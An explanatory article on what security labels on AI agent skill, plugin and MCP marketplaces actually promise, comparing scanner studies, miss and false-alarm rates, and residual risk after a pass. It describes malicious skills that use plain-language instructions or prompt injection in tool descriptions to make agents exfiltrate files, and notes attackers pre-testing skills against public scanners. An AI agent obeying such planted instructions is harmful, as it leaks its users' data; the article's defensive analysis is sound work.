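# What labels such as "scanned", "certified" and "safe" should promise for AI agent components

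## What are agent components, and what labels do they carry?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a user's behalf. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and uses whatever accounts its user has connected. Users extend their agents by installing components that other people wrote. One component might let an agent control the lights in a house, and another might let it query a company's sales database. Public marketplaces list these components as app stores list apps, and many marketplaces show a label such as "Pass", "verified" or "safe" beside each one. Someone deciding whether to install a component may have little other information about it. How useful the label is depends on what its issuer checked, and marketplaces check very different things.

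The simplest component is a skill, a folder of written instructions for an agent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the folder as containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a description and the steps of a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent uses the description to decide whether the skill suits the job, and if so it loads the full text and follows the steps. A plugin is a larger package that can bundle several skills with other parts, such as hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A calendar company might run one so that agents can read and create appointments.

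Installing any of these gives its author some of the agent's own access. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for companies that use its Claude models, rates bundled scripts a high concern because they "run with full environment access". But a skill can do harm without containing any code. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last written step tells the agent to send the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. An agent that uses an MCP server reads the server's descriptions of its tools and may treat those descriptions as instructions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) counts this risk among the problems of delegated authority.

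The access also continues after installation. Anthropic's guide advises companies to pin each skill to a fixed version, because otherwise a new upload immediately changes what their working agents run. Security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in The Hacker News in February 2026, compared skills with browser extensions. A malicious extension runs with some isolation and compromises a single system, whereas a malicious skill can reach every system for which the agent holds credentials.

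### How ClawHub checks a skill

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that quickly became popular in early 2026. Attackers soon targeted the marketplace. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, and it later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware-scanning service, would scan everything on the site.

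Under that arrangement, ClawHub packed the files of each newly uploaded skill into an archive in a fixed way, so that the same contents always produced the same archive. It then computed the archive's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes, and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had already analysed that exact archive, ClawHub got the result at once. If not, ClawHub uploaded the archive for analysis by Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool built on Google's Gemini language model. Code Insight started from SKILL.md, read the scripts and other files it referred to, and summarised what the package did. It looked for code that downloads and runs other code, access to sensitive data, network use, and instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

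ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight labeled "benign", kept "suspicious" ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. A person got involved only when someone wrote in, for example a publisher contesting a flag. ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily. Rescanning is worthwhile even when the files haven't changed, because they may match malware identified since the last scan.

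The maintainers called the scan "not a silver bullet" and gave two examples of what it would miss. A skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do something malicious does not match any virus signature, and a carefully written prompt injection (text that an agent obeys as though its user had written it) does not appear in a database of known threats. They also advised users that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". The limitation is significant because most of a skill is ordinary language. Virus signatures and threat databases cover the smaller part, and the rest depended on the judgement of one language model.

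ClawHub has since rebuilt the process more than once. By June 2026, according to a later OpenClaw post, three scanners examined each new version: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own pattern-matching rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated and actual behavior. A language-model judge called ClawScan then assessed their output together with the skill's origin and moderation history, and returned "Clean", "Suspicious" or "Malicious". Each skill also received a Skill Card listing its publisher, origin, capabilities and ClawScan findings.

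In September OpenClaw's documentation page for these checks, *Security Audits*, listed VirusTotal, SkillSpector, ClawScan's own risk analysis and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. By 25 November VirusTotal was gone from the page, which still listed the other three. Yang and colleagues' inventory of ClawHub's scanners, written that month, also omits VirusTotal. So a good result on ClawHub has depended on at least four different sets of checks in ten months, and its label has changed from "benign" to "Clean" to "Pass".

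ClawHub currently defines "Pass" as "No visible issue above low risk was found." "Visible" excludes findings in which its scanners have low confidence, which ClawHub hides from the public summary. "Review" means that the user should read the findings before installing, "Warn" marks a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means that the user should not install the skill. "Pending" and "Error" cover audits that have not finished or could not finish. ClawHub also shows a separate risk level, which measures how much power a skill would have if it worked as intended. A skill that publishes posts to a user's account may therefore carry "Review" and "Medium" without being suspected of malice. The documentation calls the audits "strong safety signals" but says they are not a guarantee.

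### What other marketplaces show

Outside firms check the skills on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* lists the firms as Gen, Socket and Snyk, and reports that more than 60,000 skills have been audited. The results appear on each skill's page and again before installation. If an audit flags a skill as malicious, skills.sh hides it from search and the leaderboard, but anyone with a direct link can still reach its page, which displays a warning.

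*The trust layer for the agentic era* (Corrons, 2026), which announced the partnership, described Gen's part as "independent safety verification". Gen's results use the word "safe" in an unusual way, because the label can appear beside a list of risks. In October, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) gave a skill called macfair a "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE", but also listed two risk categories, running commands and indirect prompt injection. It explained that the commands were standard for the task, but that the skill took in untrusted outside data without separating it from instructions. An earlier result, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentaudit-skill* (2026), put "SAFE" next to five risk categories, including remote code execution and data exfiltration.

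These results are probably not mistakes. A tool that audits software has to download things and run commands, and Gen seems to use "SAFE" for a skill whose powers fit its stated purpose. ClawHub's auditors apply much the same test and label skills that meet it "Pass". A reader who takes "SAFE" in its everyday sense will still believe more than Gen found.

A listing in the MCP Registry, the official directory of MCP servers, supports a much smaller claim. It is evidence of who published the server and of very little else. The Registry checks that whoever publishes under a name controls the matching GitHub account or web domain, so only the owner of example.com can list a server as com.example/server. It leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to other marketplaces that republish its entries. Under its moderation policy, it removes malware, spam and servers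 that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

NVIDIA calls the skills it publishes itself "verified" and attaches a cryptographic signature that covers every file in the folder. After downloading a skill, a user can confirm that it came from NVIDIA and that nobody has altered it. NVIDIA also scans and reviews its skills before signing them, but the signature can prove only origin and integrity. If the review missed something harmful, the skill would still have a valid signature. ClawHub had proposed signing but had not introduced it when Koc and colleagues wrote.

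Anthropic scans skills and plugins for malware only on Enterprise plans, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported that those plans start at 20 seats, while companies on the cheaper Team plan, which starts at two, get the same marketplace without the scan. Even on Enterprise plans, Claude does not scan MCP servers, skills that arrive through a connected MCP server, skills that users create with Claude, or anything an organisation installed before it turned scanning on. It also does not scan skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API, or anything for organisations with certain privacy settings, including those for US health data.

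Where the scan runs, it returns pass, warn or fail. A pass produces no message. A warning means that Claude could not fully verify the component, which stays usable but carries a caution banner. A fail blocks the component, although an administrator with the right permission can select "Allow anyway" where Anthropic has rolled that option out. Selecting it also removes the banner for everyone with access to that version, so an ordinary employee sees no message whether a skill passed, failed but was allowed by an administrator, or was never scanned. Anthropic states that a pass "isn't a guarantee that a skill is safe in every respect".

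Some marketplaces run no scanner. Yang and colleagues found none at SkillsMP or skills.rest. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, compared with the 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub.

### Five things a label can refer to

Many of these labels sound alike, but they answer different questions.

| What the label refers to | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the component | A server name tied to a web domain in the MCP Registry | Whether the publisher is honest or competent |
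| Whether anyone inspected it | "Audited by Gen Agent Trust Hub" | What the inspection covered and found |
| What the inspection found | "Pass" on ClawHub | Whatever the scanner cannot detect |
| Whether it met a standard | "Certified" | Whether the standard fits this component and this version |
| Whether use is safe | "Risk Level: SAFE" on skills.sh | What the user's agent can reach |

No row of the table implies the next. A skill can be malicious or harmless whether or not its publisher's identity is confirmed. An inspection can end in a bad result or an error. Certification has the fewest examples in these marketplaces. ClawScan uses a list of common risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, to guide its review, but "Pass" does not certify a skill against that list. The certifications that companies advertise, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, usually concern how an organisation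 manages information security and may not cover a particular skill.

The last row is the hardest to justify, because safety in use depends on facts that a marketplace does not have. Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose and the authority it requests fit the setting in which the agent works, and is not a property of the skill's code. A file-tidying skill poses little danger on a spare laptop but much more on a machine with access to a company's payroll. None of the three scanners they studied fully observes what an agent does once a skill is running.

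### Measuring a scanner's errors

The third row, what an inspection found, is the easiest for researchers to test. They run the scanner on components they already know to be safe or unsafe and count how often it is right. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for a marketplace of 10,000 components.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
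| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious components that the scanner flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of malicious components that it passes, here 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign components that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The false alarm rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 495 out of 585, or 85%. That share is much higher because benign components outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1.

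The base rate is the share of a marketplace's components that are malicious before any scan, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. A scanner's developer cannot learn it from a test set. Published counts give very different rates. Koi's audit of ClawHub gives a rate of 12%. ClawHub's own automated review called 206 of 67,453 skills malicious at the end of May 2026, or 0.3%, though Koc and colleagues do not present that as an estimate of the base rate. An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%.

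Part of the disagreement comes from how "malicious" is defined. When Yang and colleagues re-examined those 157 skills, they called only 95 malicious, meaning designed to compromise the user. They reclassified the others as benign, "risky" (potentially harmful but with legitimate intent) or "suspicious" (intent could not be established). Anyone who fills in the table above has to decide how to classify such cases first, because that determines which row they go in.

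The columns also involve a choice, because many scanners return only a list of findings or a score. Someone has to set a block rule, which determines when those results amount to a refusal. Tencent's scanner starts from 100 points and subtracts a penalty for each problem, but gives no final verdict. Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a block, and a single high-severity finding is enough to bring the score that low. On ClawHub, SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91% of skills, and at least one of high severity or above for 50%, so the block rule can greatly change how many skills a marketplace refuses. Blocking only on findings of high severity or above would spare many harmless skills, but would also let through any malicious skill whose findings the scanner had rated low or medium.

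## How often are the scanners behind the labels wrong?

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues reported how six scanners performed on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. They ranked the scanners by F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are right. The best scanner in use at a marketplace was Cisco's skill-scanner, which missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. The best overall was skill-vetter, which no marketplace runs. It missed 7.0% and flagged 6.3%. (A miss rate of 4.9% does not mean that 4.9% of passed skills are malicious, because that share also depends on the base rate.)

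Marketplaces use four of the six scanners. ClawHub uses its own rule engine, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, and another marketplace, SkillMD, uses SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner. The other two, skill-vetter and skillscan-security, are community projects that had done well in earlier public tests. Yang and colleagues left out the scanners from Gen, Snyk and Socket, whose results appear on skills.sh, because they run only on the firms' own servers and outsiders cannot examine how they produce their results.

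### How a scanner reaches a verdict

A rule-based scanner compares a skill's files with a list of patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Each match produces a finding with a severity, and the block rule turns the findings into a verdict. ClawHub's engine works this way and takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. Some rules look for combinations, such as the skillscan-security rule that flags a skill that both reads secrets and contacts the network. A match shows that certain text is present, but not what the text is for.

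Hybrid scanners add a language model to the rules, and the way they combine the two affects which errors they make. Cisco's scanner sends the skill's contents to the model in one prompt and merges the model's findings with those from the rules. The model can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove them, so any false alarm from the rules remains. SkillSpector has the model look for particular problems, then review all the findings, including those from the rules, and discard any it cannot confirm. This removes some false alarms but also some correct findings.

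In an agentic scanner, the language model runs the investigation itself, opening and searching files, so almost everything depends on its judgement. A.I.G gathers context, audits the code and instructions, and then reviews its own findings. skill-vetter is itself a skill, a written checklist that tells a coding agent how to audit another skill. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission to read files but not to run code or use the web.

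### The results

Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector can run with or without a language model, so the six scanners have eight modes in total. Yang and colleagues ran each mode that needs a language model separately with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The ranges below go from the best to the worst result among these three models.

| Scanner and mode | Marketplace | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
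| ClawHub's rule engine | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (rules) | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | SkillMD | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | SkillMD | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | ClawHub, SkillMD | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| A.I.G (agentic) | ClawHub | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |
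| skill-vetter (agentic) | None | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

ClawHub's rule engine flagged no benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones (7.4%), and 61 of those 66 came from a single collection. Yang and colleagues counted only the engine's "malicious" verdict as a block, so a skill it called "suspicious" counted as a pass. The engine is one of several checks on the site, and they did not measure how the checks perform together, so these figures don't show how many malicious skills get through ClawHub as a whole.

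Adding a language model usually helped. It raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 36% to at least 88%, while the false alarm rate rose by about five percentage points. But the choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of scanner. Switching SkillSpector from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 cut the share of malicious skills it missed from 31% to 6%, but raised its false alarm rate from 7% to 22%. The same switch barely improved skill-vetter's recall, from 93.0% to 94.6%, and raised its false alarm rate from 6% to 31%. A label that names only the scanner is incomplete, because changing the model can change the miss rate fivefold.

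A higher price did not guarantee better accuracy either. A.I.G with GPT-5.4 cost about 55 cents per skill, while skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent and made fewer errors of both kinds.

The test was easier than a real marketplace in one respect. Yang and colleagues left out the skills from real marketplaces that they had classed as "risky" or "suspicious", because the scanners have no separate category for them. Scanners and people are most likely to misjudge skills like these.

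### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings, up to three behind each false alarm. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. About half of the findings in this group described a skill dealing normally with an outside service. For instance, a scanner blocked a skill that places phone calls for the user because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how logging in works. A credential thief also reads a key and sends it somewhere, but theft differs in whose key it is and where it goes.

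Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a script that runs system commands. In nearly all of them, the scanner had misread the text or flagged an operation with only local, harmless inputs. A further 12% concerned gaps between a skill's description and its behaviour. Some of those gaps were real, but they came from overstated descriptions or missing permission lists and gave no evidence of malice. Instructions with a commanding tone made up 10%. One skill's instructions had the agent move on to the next phase of a task without asking the user, and a scanner treated this as an attempt to bypass the user's permission.

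In 6% of the findings, the scanner could not inspect the whole skill and counted that against it. In another 3%, a language model flagged the skill for its subject matter. For example, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill because it lacked risk warnings and did not ask for confirmation before live trades. Those are fair criticisms of the skill, but they have nothing to do with whether its author is an attacker.

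A "malicious" label can mean that the skill attacks its user, that it is badly written, that it handles something sensitive, or that the scanner could not read all of it. A user would want to know about most of these. But they call for different responses, and someone who sees only a refusal can't tell which finding led to it.

### Why scanners pass malicious skills

In 83% of the malicious skills that scanners missed when using only rules, no finding identified the harmful part. Either the rules did not cover that behaviour, or the skill's author had expressed it in ordinary language. One of the seven datasets consists largely of attacks written in prose. On that dataset, the rules in Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Adding Qwen3.6 raised these figures to 96.8% and 64.5%.

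When scanners that use a language model pass a harmful skill, they have usually found the threat at some stage. Yang and colleagues traced 1,197 misses by such scanners, counting each model's run separately and excluding a few skills that the datasets had mislabeled. In 934 of them (78%), the scanner had found the harmful behaviour. Sometimes it had graded the finding too low to trigger the block rule, and in other cases a later review had dismissed the finding as harmless, legitimate or outside the scanner's scope. The scanner A.I.G dismissed a finding about the actual attack in 324 of its 412 misses, and in 29 of those the finding was missing from the final report without explanation.

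In many of these cases, a bare "pass" label omits something the scanner detected. If the scanner graded a finding low, publishing it next to the verdict would give careful readers of the marketplace a chance to catch the error. But a finding that the review discarded would appear only in the scanner's internal log.

Grading every finding more severely would not solve the problem, because it would also block many benign skills. Undeclared network access, a common finding, appeared in 48% of malicious skills but also in 29% of benign ones.

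Better instructions to the model did help. Yang and colleagues added two passages to skill-vetter's checklist. One tells the agent not to dismiss an attack it has identified, and the other covers how to tell sensitive but legitimate behaviour from attacks. They tested the new version with GPT-5.4 on 150 benign and 150 malicious skills that they had not used before, all from one dataset. The average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9, and the number of misses fell from 11 to 6. This suggests that some of the errors in the table can be fixed with small changes to the instructions.

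### One scanner, very different results

Two papers published within a month of each other give very different figures for Cisco's scanner when it runs without a language model. Yang and colleagues found a recall of 0.36 and a false alarm rate of 0.12. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 0.55.

Much of the gap comes from the rule each study used to count a skill as flagged. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it had at least one finding of high or critical severity. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any severity as a detection, a threshold they had chosen using a separate set of 560 skills. In their test of 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the median number of alerts was one in both groups. If one alert is enough to block a skill, the scanner will catch most malicious skills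 but also block more than half of the harmless ones.

The test skills also differed, so the block rule cannot be the only explanation. Two thirds of the benign skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from a curated public list, and nobody had checked them independently. Some of the 33 alarms counted as false in that collection may therefore have been correct.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare the scanner with the same language model in two tests. Its test set has 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, all checked by hand. The table gives the results for Cisco's scanner in all three studies. The false alarm rate for Zhao and colleagues is calculated from the recall they report and the share of flags that were correct.

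| Test | Language model | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None | 36% | 12% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | None | 91% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 17% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 98% | 57% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% |

Both tests used GPT-5.4, but the false alarm rate was more than three times as high in one as in the other. The choice of benign skills is a likely reason. Zhao and colleagues filled part of their benign group with the most-installed skills on ClawHub, and popular skills may well need credentials, network access and other things that trigger scanners.

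A fourth test produced the opposite pattern. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local setup of Cisco's scanner caught between 2.5% and 8.2% of malicious skills, depending on how the researchers drew the test set, and flagged about 1% or fewer of benign skills. It caught the smallest share of malicious skills when the test skills came from sources that the rest of the benchmark did not include. The researchers also tried other rules for blocking skills, but these only traded missed malicious skills for false alarms or the reverse, and no scanner became good at avoiding both.

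Skill-vetter did best in the main comparison but badly on unfamiliar skills. Yang and colleagues ran it with Qwen3.6 on 154 malicious skills from a dataset they had not used before. It missed 109 on average, or 71%, compared with 7.0% in the earlier tests. The improved checklist did no better, with 114 misses.

A scanner that uses a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 and the same settings. On 129 skills that other researchers had collected from real marketplaces, A.I.G changed its verdict at least once for 64% of the skills, SkillSpector for 57% and Cisco's scanner for 16%. The overall scores hardly moved, because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. Most of the other datasets produced far fewer reversals. Still, a publisher whose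 skill fails could sometimes get a pass by having it scanned again.

### Generated skills and real ones

Much of the evidence comes from skills that researchers wrote or generated for testing. They know which ones are malicious and can produce as many as they need. But both the malicious and the harmless skills are limited to what the researchers thought to include.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a scanner built around a mathematical proof. In a test on 540 generated components, half of them benign, it caught 92.6% of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Bhardwaj warned that the lack of false alarms partly reflected how he had made the benign set, and that legitimate skills from real installations would be a harder test. Zhao and colleagues later ran that test. SkillFortify caught 91.5% of the malicious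 skills, but it also flagged about 80 of the 117 benign ones, or 68%.

The proof also covers less than its name might suggest. It shows that, within the scanner's model of behaviour, a component that passes cannot use powers beyond those it declares. A component can stay within its declared powers and still be malicious, and 20 of the 270 malicious components in Bhardwaj's own test passed. "Formally verified" would be misleading as a general safety label because the proof covers only that one property.

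Bhardwaj's study is also the only one of these to test MCP servers as well as skills. SkillFortify caught 84% of malicious server configurations, compared with 97% of malicious skills. A configuration file is often just a command and a few settings, so a scanner has little to analyze. Scanners' error rates on skills may therefore be a poor guide to their error rates on other components.

Skills from real marketplaces avoid the problem of invented examples, but many are copies of one another. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills found in the wild, 193 remained. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub from April 2026, 88% of them from two publishers. A scanner that recognises the work of those two publishers would score very well on that collection, but the score would be almost no evidence that it could detect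 skills from a new attacker.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) shows that scanner rankings depend on which malicious skills are tested. Its full test has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and most of the malicious ones were generated. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and flagged only 4 benign ones. Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% and flagged 82 benign ones. The scanner with the best overall score caught 98.4% but flagged 937 benign skills, or 23%. When only malicious skills found in the wild were counted, the ranking nearly reversed, and VirusTotal was among the best. The rankings differ because VirusTotal does best on malware that is already circulating, and each ranking is correct for its own test.

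It can also be hard to tell whether a skill in a real marketplace is malicious. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé built a scanner called Locate-and-Judge (*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026). A small language model picks out the passages most likely to steer an agent, and a larger model judges only those. They set the scanner's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on their calibration skills. In a laboratory test it again raised none, but it caught only about half of the malicious skills. They then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces.

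Two reviewers read 359 skills flagged either by Locate-and-Judge or by its larger model reading each skill in full. They confirmed 131 as malicious and called 27 false alarms. Another 80 were offensive security tools that were not attacks on the user. The reviewers could not settle the remaining 121, a third of the total. Etteib and colleagues report 83% precision for their method, which is 131 out of 158 and excludes the security tools and the unsettled cases. Confirmed malicious skills made up 36% of the 359.

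Of 65 malicious skills from this reviewed sample, SkillSpector caught 13, Cisco's scanner caught 10 and Locate-and-Judge caught 62. The comparison favours Locate-and-Judge, because the sample includes only skills that it or a closely related method had flagged. Still, the reviewers found dozens of harmful skills available for installation that posed as ordinary tools, and two widely used scanners missed most of the malicious skills they were tested on.

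Running a skill may reveal harmful behavior that is missed by reading it. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each test skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and gave a record of the run to a language model. Given only a skill's contents, the model caught 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. With the sandbox record added, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged 5. Combining the sandbox with rules caught 85%, also with 5 false alarms. The test was small and each skill ran only once, so a harmful step that needs a particular trigger could have gone undetected.

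Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills written to get past their system, and they say their results do not measure performance against an attacker who adapts. If a scanner's code is public, an attacker can download it and check a skill before uploading it, so recall measured on old attacks is probably too high for new ones.

### What happens on a live marketplace

Yang and colleagues also collected the SkillSpector reports that ClawHub publishes. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills on the site. That figure allows a rough check on the controlled test, in which SkillSpector's false alarm rate was between 7% and 22%. If 12% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, the highest of the published estimates, and SkillSpector caught every one, it would still have to flag 38% of the other skills to reach 45.8%. If 1% were malicious, it would have to flag about 45% of the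 others.

Some of those warnings may be reasonable, since a carelessly written skill can be worth avoiding even if it isn't malicious. But warnings against nearly half of a marketplace don't help someone much in choosing a skill. ClawHub leaves the final label to ClawScan, its language-model judge.

The share of skills that scanners flag varies widely between marketplaces. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the results that marketplaces were showing in March 2026. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the skills it had scanned and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 42%. On skills.sh, Gen flagged 14%, Snyk 8% and Socket 4%. Holzbauer and colleagues then took 27,111 skills from skills.sh that Gen, Snyk and Socket had all scanned, and added results from Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis. At least one of the five flagged 8,402 skills, but 72% of these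 were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 were flagged by all five. Three "pass" labels on a page are therefore less reassuring than they look, because another scanner might well have flagged the same skill, and a single "fail" is only weak evidence that a skill is unsafe.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise so many flags because they check each skill in isolation. Many skills are part of larger GitHub projects, where the documentation and other code can explain behaviour that looks odd. A skill that reads database passwords, for example, makes more sense inside a project for managing databases.

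They tested the idea on skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. They randomly selected 3,000 of 8,153 pairs, each consisting of a skill and the repository containing it, and were able to download 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the documentation and a sample of the code in its repository. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per pair, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly.

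The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not an estimate of how many skills in the marketplaces are malicious. It also depends heavily on the test for suspicion, because a pair stayed on the list only if the repository itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill in a respectable-looking project would have been dropped, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build such a project. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged them all benign. This supports the view that most of the flags were false alarms, but with so small a sample, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%.

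## What does a passed scan tell you about one component?

Researchers measure a scanner's recall and false alarm rate on components they have already sorted into malicious and benign. Someone who sees "Pass" beside a skill knows only the verdict and wants to know how likely the skill is to be malicious anyway. This probability, called the residual risk, depends on both rates and on the proportion of skills in the marketplace that are malicious (the base rate).

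### From error rates to residual risk

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. A scanner checks them all, but it misses 7.0% of the malicious skills and flags 6.3% of the benign ones. Yang and colleagues measured these rates for skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had the best overall result in their comparison.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
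| Malicious | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Benign | 624 | 9,276 | 9,900 |
| Total | 717 | 9,283 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,283 skills that pass, 7 are malicious. A skill that passes therefore has a 0.075% chance of being malicious, or about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The malicious components that pass make up a share b × m of the marketplace, and the benign ones that pass make up (1 − b) × (1 − f). Dividing the first share by the sum of both gives:

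residual risk = (b × m) / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

The flags are much less reliable than the passes. Only 93 of the 717 flagged skills (13%) are malicious, because benign skills are far more common. Anyone who treats every flagged publisher as an attacker will be wrong about seven times in eight.

In the same comparison, ClawHub's rule engine caught 7.4% of malicious skills and flagged no benign ones. In this marketplace it would pass about 93 malicious skills along with all 9,900 benign ones, so the residual risk would be 0.93%, barely below the 1% before the scan. Its operator could still truthfully say that the engine raises no false alarms and that more than 99% of the skills it passes are harmless, but an operator who approved every skill unread would also be right 99% of the time.

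### When a pass is evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the number of malicious components for each benign one. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. A pass multiplies them by m / (1 − f), the rate at which malicious components pass divided by the rate at which benign ones do. For skill-vetter this factor is 0.075, so a pass cuts the odds to about a thirteenth of what they were. For ClawHub's engine it is 0.93, so a pass leaves them nearly unchanged.

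A label justifies more confidence only if the factor is below 1, meaning benign components are more likely to receive the label than malicious ones. Recall alone can't show whether a scanner meets this condition. A scanner that flagged 90% of all skills at random would catch 90% of the malicious ones, but a pass would be uninformative because benign and malicious skills would both pass 10% of the time. If malicious components are more likely to receive a label than benign ones, the label justifies less confidence, as Benjamin Edelman found with one early seal for websites.

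The next table applies the rule to several published tests, always starting from a base rate of 1%.

| Scanner and test | Recall | False alarm rate | Residual risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.075% |
| VirusTotal, malicious skills found in the wild, *MalSkillBench* | 87.9% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only, Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 0.20% |
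| Cisco's scanner with a language model, Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% | 0.45% |
| SkillFortify, random test set, *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55.3% | 42.1% | 0.77% |
| VirusTotal, all malicious skills, *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.79% |
| ClawHub's rule engine, Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% | 0.93% |
| Cisco's scanner, local setup, unfamiliar sources, *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.99% |

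SkillFortify caught more than half of the malicious skills and VirusTotal about a fifth, yet someone who picks a skill that passed faces nearly the same risk that it is malicious with either scanner. SkillFortify also flagged 42% of the benign skills, so it passes a much smaller pool, and malicious skills make up about as large a share of that pool as of VirusTotal's. SkillFortify would still be the better choice for a marketplace that blocks every flagged skill and cares only about how many malicious ones remain.

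VirusTotal appears twice because its recall depends heavily on the test. If most attackers reuse malware that is already circulating, a pass from VirusTotal reduces the risk about eightfold. If they write new attacks like the generated ones in *MalSkillBench*, of which VirusTotal caught only about 7%, a pass reduces the risk by only about 7%. Skill-vetter, which has the best result in the table, is just as dependent on the test, and it missed 71% of the malicious skills in an unfamiliar dataset. With that miss rate and the same false alarm rate, the residual risk in the example would be 0.76%, ten times the figure calculated above.

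### Installing thirty skills

Small risks add up over many installations. If each passed skill has a residual risk r of being malicious, the chance that at least one of n skills is malicious is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For someone who installs 30 skills that skill-vetter passed, the chance is about 2%. It is 24% with ClawHub's rule engine and 26% with no scan.

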